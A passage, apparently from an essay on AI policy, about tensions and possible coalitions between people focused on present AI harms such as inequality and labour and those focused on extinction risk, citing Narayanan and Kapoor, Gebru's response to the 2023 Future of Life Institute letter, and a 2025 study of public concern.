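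Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that every measure can address both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that drastic action against superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI is a normal technology, whose main dangers include inequality. If a government licensed only a few companies to build powerful models, it would have fewer laboratories to watch, but it would strengthen companies that critics already consider too powerful. The two camps would then want opposite laws, and more attention would not resolve their disagreement.

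Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the recommendations in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, including watermarks that help people recognise AI-made media, and had proposed similar measures two years earlier. But they rejected the letter because its talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what AI systems could do. They also wanted immigrants, artists and gig workers to have a say in the rules, which an agreement between two groups of experts on a bill would not guarantee.

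A coalition may also last only as long as it is useful to both sides. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for groups that campaign on AI, found that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action, while people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is one more sign that talk of extinction does not crowd out the public's other concerns. It also gives people who mainly fear extinction a tactical reason to talk about present harms. Their allies will want to know whether they would still support a law on workplace surveillance if it did nothing to slow the leading laboratories.
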